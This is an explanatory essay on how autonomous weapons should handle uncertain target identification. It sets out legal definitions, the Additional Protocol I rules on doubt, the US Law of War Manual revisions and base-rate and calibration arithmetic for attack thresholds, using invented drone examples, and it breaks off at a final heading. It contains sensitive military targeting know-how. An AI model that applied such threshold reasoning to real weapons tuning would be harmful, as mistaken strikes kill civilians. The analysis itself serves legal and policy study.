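# How autonomous weapons should act when target identification is uncertain

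## What an autonomous weapon decides and how it can be wrong

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. People specify in advance what kind of target to attack and where to look, and the weapon finds individual targets of that kind on its own. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked like this since 1980. Small drones that pick out a vehicle or a fuel tank through a camera are much newer. In both cases, a computer compares what the sensors detect with a target profile, a stored description of permitted targets, and the match is never certain. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the weapon should do when the match is doubtful.

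### Which weapons count

The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (reprinted with commentary in Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon that needs nothing more from its operator in order to fire is autonomous even if the operator is watching and can switch it off.

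The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has picked the individual target or a "specific target group", however much of the flying and aiming the machine does. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. So a missile that a soldier fires at the four tanks on a given ridge is semi-autonomous, while one sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. Scharre, who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, calls this the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. The classification doesn't depend on how advanced the electronics are, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, points out.

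According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attack. Sensors pick up heat, light, movement, shape, weight or radio emissions, and the weapon applies force when these fit a generalised profile, such as the infrared signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who switches the weapon on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. The ICRC's description covers landmines, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but not weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already chosen.

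In 2026, a group of government experts at the UN in Geneva settled on similar wording, but for *lethal* autonomous weapons, meaning those that can attack "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the phrase excludes very little, because debris from an attack on equipment can kill people on the ground. The wording is not yet binding. In November 2026, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

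### One engagement from start to finish

In an invented example, a commander sends a drone to attack military fuel trucks along ten kilometres of road for one hour, to stop fuel from reaching the enemy's front line. Before launch, people set the target profile (roughly, what such a truck looks like from above), the area, the time limit and the attack threshold, which is the level of certainty the weapon must reach before it may attack. In this example, the threshold is 0.90.

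After activation, the drone operates on its own. It flies to the road and films what is below. Its software must first detect an object, and it may miss a truck under trees. If it detects something, the recognition software compares the object with the target profile and gives it a confidence score, a number for how well the two match. Suppose the first vehicle scores 0.83. The drone does not attack, because the score is below the 0.90 threshold. The score is not necessarily a true probability, so 0.83 may not mean an 83 per cent chance that the vehicle is a military fuel truck.

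Abstention means not attacking because identification is too uncertain. The drone might then wait, circle for another look, end its mission or, if it still has a radio link, ask a person. If it circles and the view from a lower angle raises the score to 0.94, it attacks.

Weapons in service follow much the same sequence. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun, searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the cycle. "Decides" is a loose word for this. Sari, a professor of international law, argues that selection is not fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the category of target and the machine only finds instances of it. A person also chose the 0.90 threshold, perhaps months earlier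 in an office, without seeing the vehicle that would score 0.83.

### Wrong target, wrong bystanders, wrong spot

People often speak of a weapon's "collateral risk" as if it were one quantity. It lumps together events with quite different causes.

The drone over the road may take a dairy's milk tanker for a military fuel truck and destroy it. That is misidentification. Or it may attack a real military fuel truck and kill the family in the car behind. That is incidental harm: harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack directed at a lawful target, the thing most people mean by collateral damage. Or it may pick the right truck, on an empty stretch of road, and miss, so that the warhead goes off against a farmhouse. That is inaccuracy. (On paper the farmhouse may count as incidental harm too, since the attack was directed at a lawful target, but the cause is a failure of guidance.)

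The milk tanker is the only case that is a problem of identification, so it is the only one where the attack threshold helps. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would not protect the farmhouse or the family in the car, though a smaller warhead or a later strike might have spared the family. These kinds of error are easy to confuse after a strike. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had most likely selected propane tanks and then missed them.

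A weapon can also misidentify a target when its recognition software makes no mistake. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops for a while and then went back to carrying only civilians before the strike. A weapon looking for that bus could find it and give it a confidence score of 0.99. The score would be accurate, because it measures how well an object fits the target profile, but the bus would still be a civilian object. Whether an object is a lawful target can depend on facts that no camera picks up, such as who is using it at the time, so no confidence threshold would protect the people on the bus.

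### Two errors and one threshold

If we ignore harm to bystanders and errors in aim, each object the weapon encounters is either a lawful target or not, and the weapon either attacks it or does not.

| | The object is a lawful target | The object is not a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapon attacks** | Intended result | False positive: the weapon has taken a civilian person or object, or another protected one, for a target |
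| **The weapon does not attack** | Missed target: the weapon failed to recognise the target, or declined to attack it | Correct restraint |

Abstention belongs to the bottom row. It is the right outcome when the vehicle is the milk tanker and a missed target when the vehicle is the fuel truck, but nobody knows for sure which column applies at the moment of choice. The bottom row also contains targets that involved no uncertain identification, because the weapon never detected them.

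Raising the threshold spares more civilian vehicles but also misses more military ones, because their scores overlap. Mud, shade and an awkward angle lower the score of a real military fuel truck, while a civilian tanker on the same chassis can score nearly as high as a military one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of each drive down the road. At a threshold of 0.70, the drone attacks 90 military trucks and 20 civilian tankers. At 0.90, it attacks 60 military trucks and 4 civilian tankers, so the higher threshold spares 16 more civilian vehicles but lets 30 more military ones through. With the same camera, software and view of the road, changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. To do that, the weapon needs something that better separates the two sets of scores, such as a closer look or a second kind of sensor.

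A drone with a threshold that nothing can reach would produce no false positives, but it could not attack anything. Directive 3000.09 rules this out. It requires the military to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks, but its glossary, which Scharre reprints, defines minimising as reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly not as "never engaging targets". The glossary does not specify what level is acceptable.

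### From missiles to trucks

For decades this trade-off was fairly mild because autonomous weapons looked for targets such as rockets, shells and radars. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari lists it with the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, the German MANTIS system against rockets and shells, and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a radar to attack. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) explains that Israel's Iron Dome assesses an object found by its radar using such things as direction and speed.

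Very little that civilians own behaves like an incoming missile, so the scores for missiles and civilian objects barely overlap, and the exact threshold matters less than it does on the road. Aircraft are harder to tell apart because airliners and bombers fly in the same airspace. It also helps that, according to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

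A camera-guided drone that looks for trucks, buses or fuel tanks has none of these advantages. Civilians own the same objects, often the same models, and use them in the same places. Hardware is not an obstacle to building such drones. A classifier trained on a single class of object can run on a consumer minicomputer, and the minicomputer model that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones starts at $249, Hindustan Times reports. Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of targets and more places. The choice of threshold matters most in those places.

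### What is in use in 2026

Much of what is called autonomy in the war in Ukraine falls outside the definitions above. Typically, an operator finds and designates a target, and software guides the drone for the last seconds of flight, keeping its lock on the target after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting figure, so the number of strikes is unclear. The ministry also said that a human decides whether to use the technology. A person has looked at the target and chosen it, though the drone can still make an error, such as drifting from the designated vehicle to the one next to it.

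Drones that choose their own targets are rarer and harder to document. The clearest public case is the Zaporizhzhia drone, which its operators sent to an area without designating a target. It is unclear how many others there are. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is inconsistent. It calls Russia's V2U drone the closest anyone has come to "true end-to-end edge autonomy", which it says nobody has fielded, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The inconsistency is partly due to CSIS's demanding definition of end-to-end autonomy, which requires a drone to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. A drone that follows a preloaded route to a town and attacks whatever there fits its target profile would fall well short of that definition, but both the Pentagon and the ICRC would still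 consider it an autonomous weapon.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg in June 2026 that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The same report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an unpublished April revision of American targeting doctrine, which says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon's statement covers only its AI, and older automated defences such as Phalanx meet Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon without using AI. That definition may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new text appears to be public yet.

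All such counts deserve some suspicion, because a drone that follows a person's choice can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that makes its own, and differ only in software. Investigators could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drone had done because its computer was unencrypted. No such evidence exists for most attacks, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how far a person was involved.

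The rule has to settle whether the weapon attacks the vehicle at 0.83 or stands down, however many such drones exist. The law of armed conflict favors standing down, since it treats people, and objects that civilians normally use, as civilian in case of doubt. A commander who needs the fuel stopped may favor attacking. The rule also has to account for what an enemy will do once it knows how the weapon behaves, since the Pentagon lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure in these weapons.

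## What the law requires when there is doubt

The rules on doubt come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. Its drafters had officers and soldiers in mind, and no rule in the law of armed conflict mentions confidence scores. The rules on doubt also govern a drone that selects fuel trucks to attack on its own, but lawyers disagree about how much certainty the rules require and whether anyone can finish checking a target before the drone has found it.

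### Four provisions

The Protocol allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An army fuel truck normally qualifies, but a dairy's milk tanker does not unless the enemy is using it to carry diesel.

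Two articles make up the doubt rule. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

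The narrower wording matters for the vehicle that scored 0.83. Article 52(3) fits a case where the attacker can see that a vehicle is a milk tanker but is unsure whether the enemy is using it for military purposes. With the drone's target, it is unclear whether the vehicle is a milk tanker or an army truck. On a literal reading, Article 52(3) doesn't quite cover this case, since nobody yet knows whether the object is of a civilian kind.

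Article 57(2)(a)(i) closes the gap by requiring those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. An attacker who does not know what the vehicle is has not verified it. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law with a post at the US military academy at West Point, sees little practical difference between the doubt rule and this duty to verify. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), he writes that the presumption of civilian status is more accurately described as an obligation to identify the target as a military objective.

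Once an attack is under way, Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack would cause excessive incidental harm. According to a 1973 draft commentary that Sari cites, the people who carry out an attack need duties of their own because earlier observations may prove partly wrong and a lot can change between the plan and the strike. The provision clearly covers a drone whose camera picks up a dairy's name on the final dive. It is less help when a vehicle's identification score stays at 0.83, because "apparent" is a stronger word than "doubtful".

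The verification duty requires attackers to make an effort, so they can fulfil it and still be wrong. One early draft would have required them to "ensure" that their targets were military. Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and states settled on requiring what is feasible, which they understand as what is practically possible in the circumstances. Sari lists military considerations that affect what is feasible, including danger to the troops who would have to check the target and competing demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft.

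Courts also judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* traces this principle, the "Rendulic Rule", to the Hostages Case, a war crimes trial of German officers after the Second World War. The paper compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can see and hear that an enemy soldier is helpless, with a helicopter crew overhead who cannot. The infantryman must therefore meet a higher standard. The same reasoning can raise the standard for a drone. A second pass puts no crew in danger, so a commander will find it harder to argue that another look was not feasible.

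### Which states the rules bind

According to Schmitt, the Protocol bound 174 states in 2023, but not the United States. Customary law, however, binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Sari notes that the verification duty is customary law. Schmitt cites the 2004 Blaškić appeal judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which treated the presumption about people as customary law too.

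The United States can hardly dispute that some rule like Article 52(3) exists for objects. In 1999 it joined a 1996 protocol on landmines that repeats the article's wording, and the 1997 letter submitting the protocol to the Senate described the obligation as already part of customary law for all weapons. The current disagreement is over how much doubt it takes to stop an attack.

### How much doubt is too much

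The treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes the strictest position, that planners with even slight doubt must call for more information. Sari reports that lawyers have widely rejected this as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. He and Schmitt collect a range of other wordings from states and expert groups.

| Wording | Where it appears | When an attack may go ahead |
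|---|---|---|
| "Near certainty" | US policy for counterterrorism strikes | Almost no doubt remains |
| "Reasonable certainty" | French and Spanish manuals, NATO targeting doctrine, a US rules-of-engagement card for Iraq | The evidence supports a firm conclusion, though some doubt may remain |
| "More likely than not" | Norwegian manual | The target is probably lawful |
| "Substantial doubt" | British manual | No substantial doubt remains |
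| Reasonable attacker | An expert manual on air and missile warfare | A reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would not hold back |

These wordings set different standards. Suppose an officer has good grounds to put the chance that a vehicle is military at 60 per cent. That satisfies Norway's wording, but it falls short of "near certainty" and very probably of "reasonable certainty". The British wording rules out the attack if a 40 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is a substantial doubt, and it is hard to argue that it isn't.

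Unlike the other rules in the table, "near certainty" was an American counterterrorism standard that demanded more care than the law requires. A government can set such a standard for political or practical reasons. Sari treats requirements for "positive identification" similarly, as policies for carrying out the law that are poor evidence of what the law itself demands.

The reasonable-attacker test has the widest support among international lawyers, partly because it doesn't specify a level of certainty. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar test in the 2003 Galić case, holding that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the circumstances and on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. Such a test suits a court reviewing a single strike, but is less useful to someone who has to enter a threshold before the weapon takes off.

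The law still rules out some justifications for an attack. In the Strugar case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the tribunal did not accept an unsupported claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence that the particular target was military and found none.

### The US Law of War Manual, 2015 to 2026

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual is the main legal guidance for American forces. Its first edition, in 2015, denied that customary law contained any legal presumption of civilian status, for persons or for objects. The claim about objects was especially odd after the 1997 letter to the Senate. In 2016 Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman called the passage "clearly mistaken" and asked for a correction in that year's update, but the update did not include one. By 2019 a handbook for the Army and the Marine Corps told troops to treat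 doubtful persons and objects as civilian, but presented this as practice and policy.

The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) announces the change, which includes a rewritten section on assessing information and a new one on verifying targets. If nothing shows whether a man is a fighter, he counts as a civilian, and being of military age is not enough to change that.

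The same section allows an attack despite some doubt. Commanders must decide in good faith on the information they have, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. Evidence can therefore overcome the presumption. The word "indicates" leaves open how strong that evidence must be, since it could mean anything from a hint to near-proof. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, judged that the revision significantly changed the Pentagon's reading of the law but created confusion about how to carry it out.

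The 2023 text still appears to be in force, since Sari, who last checked his online sources in August 2026, cites it as the current edition. NDTV reports that the unpublished targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 has new material on reducing civilian harm. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has left only a handful of people in the programme that advised commanders on civilian harm, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had warned him that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Pentagon may now revive part of the programme. A presumption that can be rebutted by information protects civilians only if someone collects that information, and the programme's staff had been working on a picture of daily life in combat zones.

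### Whether a valuable target justifies more doubt

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, argue against seeking a single level of certainty because it would reflect neither how armed forces choose targets nor the balance between military need and humanity on which this part of the law rests. Under the alternative Schmitt later described, an attacker may accept more uncertainty for a more valuable target and less for a less valuable one. The worse a mistake would be for civilians, the less reasonable it is to attack.

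Two vehicles might be equally hard to identify. The first may be a launcher about to fire rockets at a town, and the second may be a truck whose loss would delay a fuel delivery by a day. On this argument, an attacker may accept more doubt about the first. But if the first might instead be a bus full of passengers, the risk to them is a reason for more restraint.

The idea has a precedent in the proportionality rule, which allows more incidental harm when the expected military advantage is greater. In assessing that advantage, Schmitt discounts the target's value for three kinds of uncertainty: whether the identification is right, whether the strike will destroy the target, and whether its destruction will achieve what the attacker wants. For example, destroying one launcher may achieve little if the enemy has ten more nearby. Schmitt and Schauss express these relationships in formulas but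 warn against applying them mechanically.

Much of this is now widely agreed. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, the standard of doubt depends partly on how urgent the situation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The US Manual lists similar factors, including the expected military advantage.

A sliding scale may set no minimum level of certainty for an attack. Suppose each of 100 vehicles has a one-in-five chance of being a rocket launcher, and a launcher is valuable enough to justify attacking at those odds. An attacker who strikes all of them would destroy about 20 launchers and 80 civilian vehicles. An officer might defend any one of those strikes, but the pattern is very hard to reconcile with a duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The problem is worse for an autonomous weapon because it can apply the same low threshold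 to every vehicle it encounters.

A firmer minimum, such as Norway's "more likely than not", would prevent this. Schmitt, Hathaway and Lederman went further in 2016. They proposed that the Manual recognise a presumption of civilian status at least when the commander has little or no reason to think the person belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking part in the fighting, when most of the evidence points to a civilian, or when the commander is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. Sari also cites the legal scholar Jean-François Quéguiner, who holds that an attack on mere suspicion automatically violates the principle of distinction.

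Schmitt has supported both ideas, and they are compatible. The law could require an attacker to be fairly confident in every case, and more confident when the target is minor or a mistake would kill many people. This is probably the best reading of the law, since a presumption of civilian status would mean very little if an attacker could strike a target that was probably civilian whenever the expected military advantage was large enough.

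In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023), also published in the Articles of War series, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts object to the word "presumption" itself. Schmitt takes this concern seriously, though he does not name the colleagues who hold it. He writes that soldiers ask themselves whether they are looking at a lawful target, not whether they have rebutted a presumption, and that courtroom language might make them hesitate too long. He hopes that training and clear rules of engagement will prevent that.

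This dispute is about human psychology, and it mostly disappears when a computer applies the rule. A drone programmed to "presume it is civilian unless the score reaches 0.90" would act the same as one programmed to "attack only if the score reaches 0.90", so the choice of threshold matters much more than the wording.

### Whether software can apply the rule

Sari divides verification into four elements. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether an object is legally a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. He calls the last element individuation. On the fuel-truck mission, people settle the legal element before launch by deciding that army fuel trucks on this road, as a category, are military objectives. The drone does much of the rest, including individuation, when it treats a particular vehicle as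 a member of that category.

Sari argues that the doubt rule prescribes what must happen when information is insufficient, but not who or what must notice the insufficiency. A weapon that holds fire when its confidence is below a set level treats the object as civilian, as the rule requires. People remain accountable for whether that level was high enough.

Damian Copeland, whose book on legal reviews of autonomous weapons Sari discusses, argues that "recognise" and "doubt" seem to describe human thinking, so a state could insist that the law requires people to perform or directly control these steps. A drone with a confidence score of 0.83 has no doubts, only a score below its threshold. Sari's answer is fairly persuasive, because the driver of a milk tanker is protected if the drone does not fire, regardless of what happens inside it.

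The ICRC's stronger objection is that some of the relevant facts cannot be turned into a target profile at all. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he means to help the other side, he may be taking a direct part in hostilities and can lawfully be attacked while he does so. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases. The ICRC concludes that judgements about a person's status, including in cases of doubt, cannot be reduced to numbers, and it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

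Surrender is more disputed. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics of these weapons overstate what the law requires, because a soldier who surrenders has to express the intention clearly and the attacker need not guess it. The article claims that machines can reliably recognise a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands, and that some existing platforms already have this function. The ICRC replies that the meaning of gestures depends on context. For example, some states take a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to talk. Better sensors and more testing could settle part of this argument, but they would not help with the thief, because cameras cannot record his motive.

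Objects are easier, though some are much easier than others. Sari compares two designs. The Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and confirms its target by the signal, which is what makes the object a target. The second design is a hypothetical weapon based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition, that searches an area for several types of military vehicle. It relies on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. The fuel-truck drone has the same weakness, because it is meant to find vehicles that supply an army but can only detect vehicles of a certain shape.

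### When verification is complete

Sari and the ICRC disagree most sharply about timing. Sari argues that the duty applies to the specific object the weapon is about to hit. A commander can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object the sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. The case law supports him. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the Yugoslavia tribunal judged attacks by who was targeted in each incident and refused to judge them by the character of the zone where they took place. When the commander activates the drone, there is no specific vehicle to verify, so Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty at that point and that it continues until the weapon has selected its target.

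Verification must then be completed after launch. The weapon could send what it sees to a person who decides, or verify the target itself if it is good enough. Failing that, its makers could program it to break off the attack whenever it meets a question it cannot handle. Sari argues that if a person could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires involving that person, all else being equal. A commander with a working radio link and a few minutes to spare would struggle to justify not using them. If the delay would let the target escape and a human check would add little protection, the law allows the machine to verify the target, provided it can do so well enough.

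The ICRC starts instead from the premise that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. They must do so before activation, because no person intervenes afterward. In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be able to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, and wherever and whenever it occurs while the weapon is active. The ICRC accepts that this is possible, but only under strict limits. It would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

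Sari thinks this position is self-defeating. If people must complete all verification before launch, and part of it cannot be done before launch, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't, so it must allow that a machine may do some of the legal work.

This argument is hard to answer logically, but it does not refute the ICRC's practical point. For example, a weapon might hunt a type of enemy submarine by its sonar signature, in waters where nothing else sounds like one. Before launch, the user can be confident that whatever triggers the weapon will be a lawful target. The machine still selects the individual target, but it has hardly any opportunity to get it wrong. Here the two positions lead to nearly the same conduct.

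The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By that standard, the commander in the first section's invented example could not lawfully launch the drone, because it attacks 4 of every 100 civilian tankers even at a threshold of 0.90. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, by contrast, concludes that using an anti-tank weapon in an area with civilian construction machinery might be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage.

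Neither view fits the existing rules perfectly. The ICRC's view leaves little room for error, although the treaty's drafters deliberately chose a feasibility standard that allows for some honest mistakes. The article weighs civilian objects that the weapon would attack by mistake as if they were incidental harm. But the proportionality rule concerns harm from attacks on real military objectives, and Schmitt keeps it separate from verification even though he uses a similar balance for both. Also, a commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will hit about one civilian tanker in 25 has foreseen those errors, which makes them much harder to call honest mistakes than a soldier's misjudgment of one vehicle.

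### Why a threshold of 0.90 is not the legal test

A fixed confidence threshold for attacking can help an armed force obey the law. People can debate the threshold before the mission, when nobody is under fire, and testers can measure how the weapon performs at that setting. Afterwards, investigators can check whether the weapon kept to it. Fatigue and grief, which can affect a human operator's judgment, will not lead the weapon to attack below the threshold.

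The threshold is still not a legal standard, because what a reasonable attacker would do depends on circumstances that can change while the threshold stays the same. A threshold of 0.90 may be defensible on a supply road that civilians have left but reckless there a day later, when families return with tankers of drinking water.

A score above the threshold also doesn't show that the attacker did everything feasible. If the drone reaches 0.91 on its first pass, has fuel for another half hour, and could read the writing on the tank from the other side, the duty to verify includes taking that second look. A civilian object can also score high, like the bus that had stopped carrying troops. Conversely, if the vehicle scores 0.83, below the threshold, an operator who recognises it over a video link from that morning's reconnaissance photographs may have enough information to attack it lawfully.

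The expert manuals do not set a level of certainty, and Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one. A legal reviewer will still have to judge whether 0.90 was a reasonable setting for this drone on this road. That depends on how many of the vehicles scoring above 0.90 are really milk tankers, which the reviewer cannot tell from the score alone.

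## Estimating how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing

At a threshold of 0.90, the drone in the invented example attacks 60 of every 100 military fuel trucks and 4 of every 100 civilian tankers. If equal numbers of each use the road, about 94 per cent of its attacks will hit military trucks. If the road carries 5 military trucks and 100 civilian tankers, the drone will attack about 3 military trucks and 4 civilian tankers, so most of its attacks will be mistakes. The camera, software and threshold are the same in both cases, so a reviewer cannot predict the share of mistaken attacks from a single accuracy figure for the drone.

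### Three armoured vehicles and thirty school buses

Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, gives a starker example in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). His hypothetical drone circles an area until it finds an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In tests, it recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles, but it also mistakes 10 per cent of school buses for armoured vehicles.

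The 99 per cent is a detection rate, the share of lawful targets that the weapon recognises. The 10 per cent is a false positive rate, the share of other objects that it mistakes for targets. Testers can measure both. But a commander needs to know what share of the attacks will hit the wrong thing, and that also depends on the base rate, the share of objects the weapon will encounter that are lawful targets.

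Trumbull doesn't say how many vehicles of each kind are in the area. If there are 3 armoured vehicles and 30 school buses, we should expect 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 correct reports and 0.10 × 30 = 3 false ones. The weapon attacks every vehicle it reports, so about half its attacks would be on school buses.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. Before the drone reports anything, the chance that any one of these vehicles is armoured is 3 in 33. Once the drone has reported a vehicle as armoured, the chance that it really is armoured is:

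(0.99 × 3/33) ÷ (0.99 × 3/33 + 0.10 × 30/33) = 0.497

The part before the division sign is the chance that a vehicle is armoured and the drone reports it. The part after the sign is the chance that the drone reports a vehicle, rightly or wrongly.

The calculation is easier in odds. The odds that a vehicle is armoured start at 1 to 10. A report multiplies them by 9.9, which is 0.99 divided by 0.10, and so brings them to 0.99 to 1. The 9.9 describes the drone, and the 1 to 10 describes the place. Changing only the place gives very different results:

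| Armoured vehicles | School buses | Correct attacks expected | Wrong attacks expected | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 29.7 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.97 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 3 | 30 | 2.97 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.97 | 30 | 91% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the weapon classifies correctly, hides this problem. With 3 armoured vehicles and 30 buses, the drone classifies 90.8 per cent of the vehicles correctly. A drone that classified every vehicle as a bus, and so never attacked, would classify 90.9 per cent correctly.

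These figures are averages over many drones, because each drone can attack only once. If enough drones fly to examine all 30 buses, and errors on different buses are independent, the chance that they attack none of them is about 4 per cent.

The false positive rate also differs between kinds of object. Suppose the same area contains 200 cars, and the drone mistakes only 1 car in 200 for an armoured vehicle. That adds one more expected wrong attack, so even a very low error rate matters if the object is common.

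Rare targets cause the same trouble in other detection systems. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) describes an imaginary air cargo scanner that catches 90 per cent of bombs and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless items. If 1 item in 100 contains a bomb, only 15 per cent of the alarms are real. Cazares warns that operators of such systems may start to ignore the alarms or switch the system off. An autonomous weapon responds to a false alarm with an attack rather than a search, and it has no operator to become sceptical of its alarms.

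A commander will rarely know the base rate precisely. Cazares suggests estimating it roughly from past data and intelligence. The number of civilian vehicles can change within hours, as when a curfew ends or families flee a town, so it is safer to do the calculation with both a low and a high estimate. Commanders can also change the base rate, for example by flying at night, when school buses are off the road.

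### What a confidence score is worth

The confidence score for each vehicle would solve much of this problem if it were a true probability. Calibration measures how close the scores are to true probabilities. A weapon is well calibrated if nine in ten of the objects it scores at 90 per cent are targets, seven in ten of those it scores at 70 per cent are targets, and so on.

Testers can check the software's calibration by grouping objects with similar scores and counting the targets in each group. If 180 of 200 vehicles with scores around 0.90 are targets, the software is well calibrated in that range. If only 120 are targets, the software is overconfident, and a score of 0.90 means a 60 per cent chance that the vehicle is a target. Calibration matters most near the attack threshold, where a small error in the score can change whether the weapon attacks.

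Software that is well calibrated in a test may be poorly calibrated in the field. Suppose testers show Trumbull's drone equal numbers of armoured vehicles and school buses. When it reports an armoured vehicle, it will be right 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.10) = 91 per cent of the time, so software that gave each such report a score of 0.91 would be well calibrated in that test. Over an area with ten buses for every armoured vehicle, a report with the same score would have only a 50 per cent chance of being right. The score becomes wrong because the proportion of buses is higher, even though the software and the appearance of the vehicles have not changed.

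Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct this error. A score of 0.91 corresponds to odds of about 9.9 to 1. The odds of meeting an armoured vehicle were 1 to 1 in the test but are 1 to 10 in the field, so the odds that a reported vehicle is armoured must also fall by a factor of ten, to 0.99 to 1. The correction works only if the weapon recognises each kind of vehicle as well in the field as in the test.

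Calibration is also not enough on its own. If 9 per cent of the vehicles in an area are armoured, software that gave every vehicle a score of 0.09 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish a tank from a bus.

### New places and new angles

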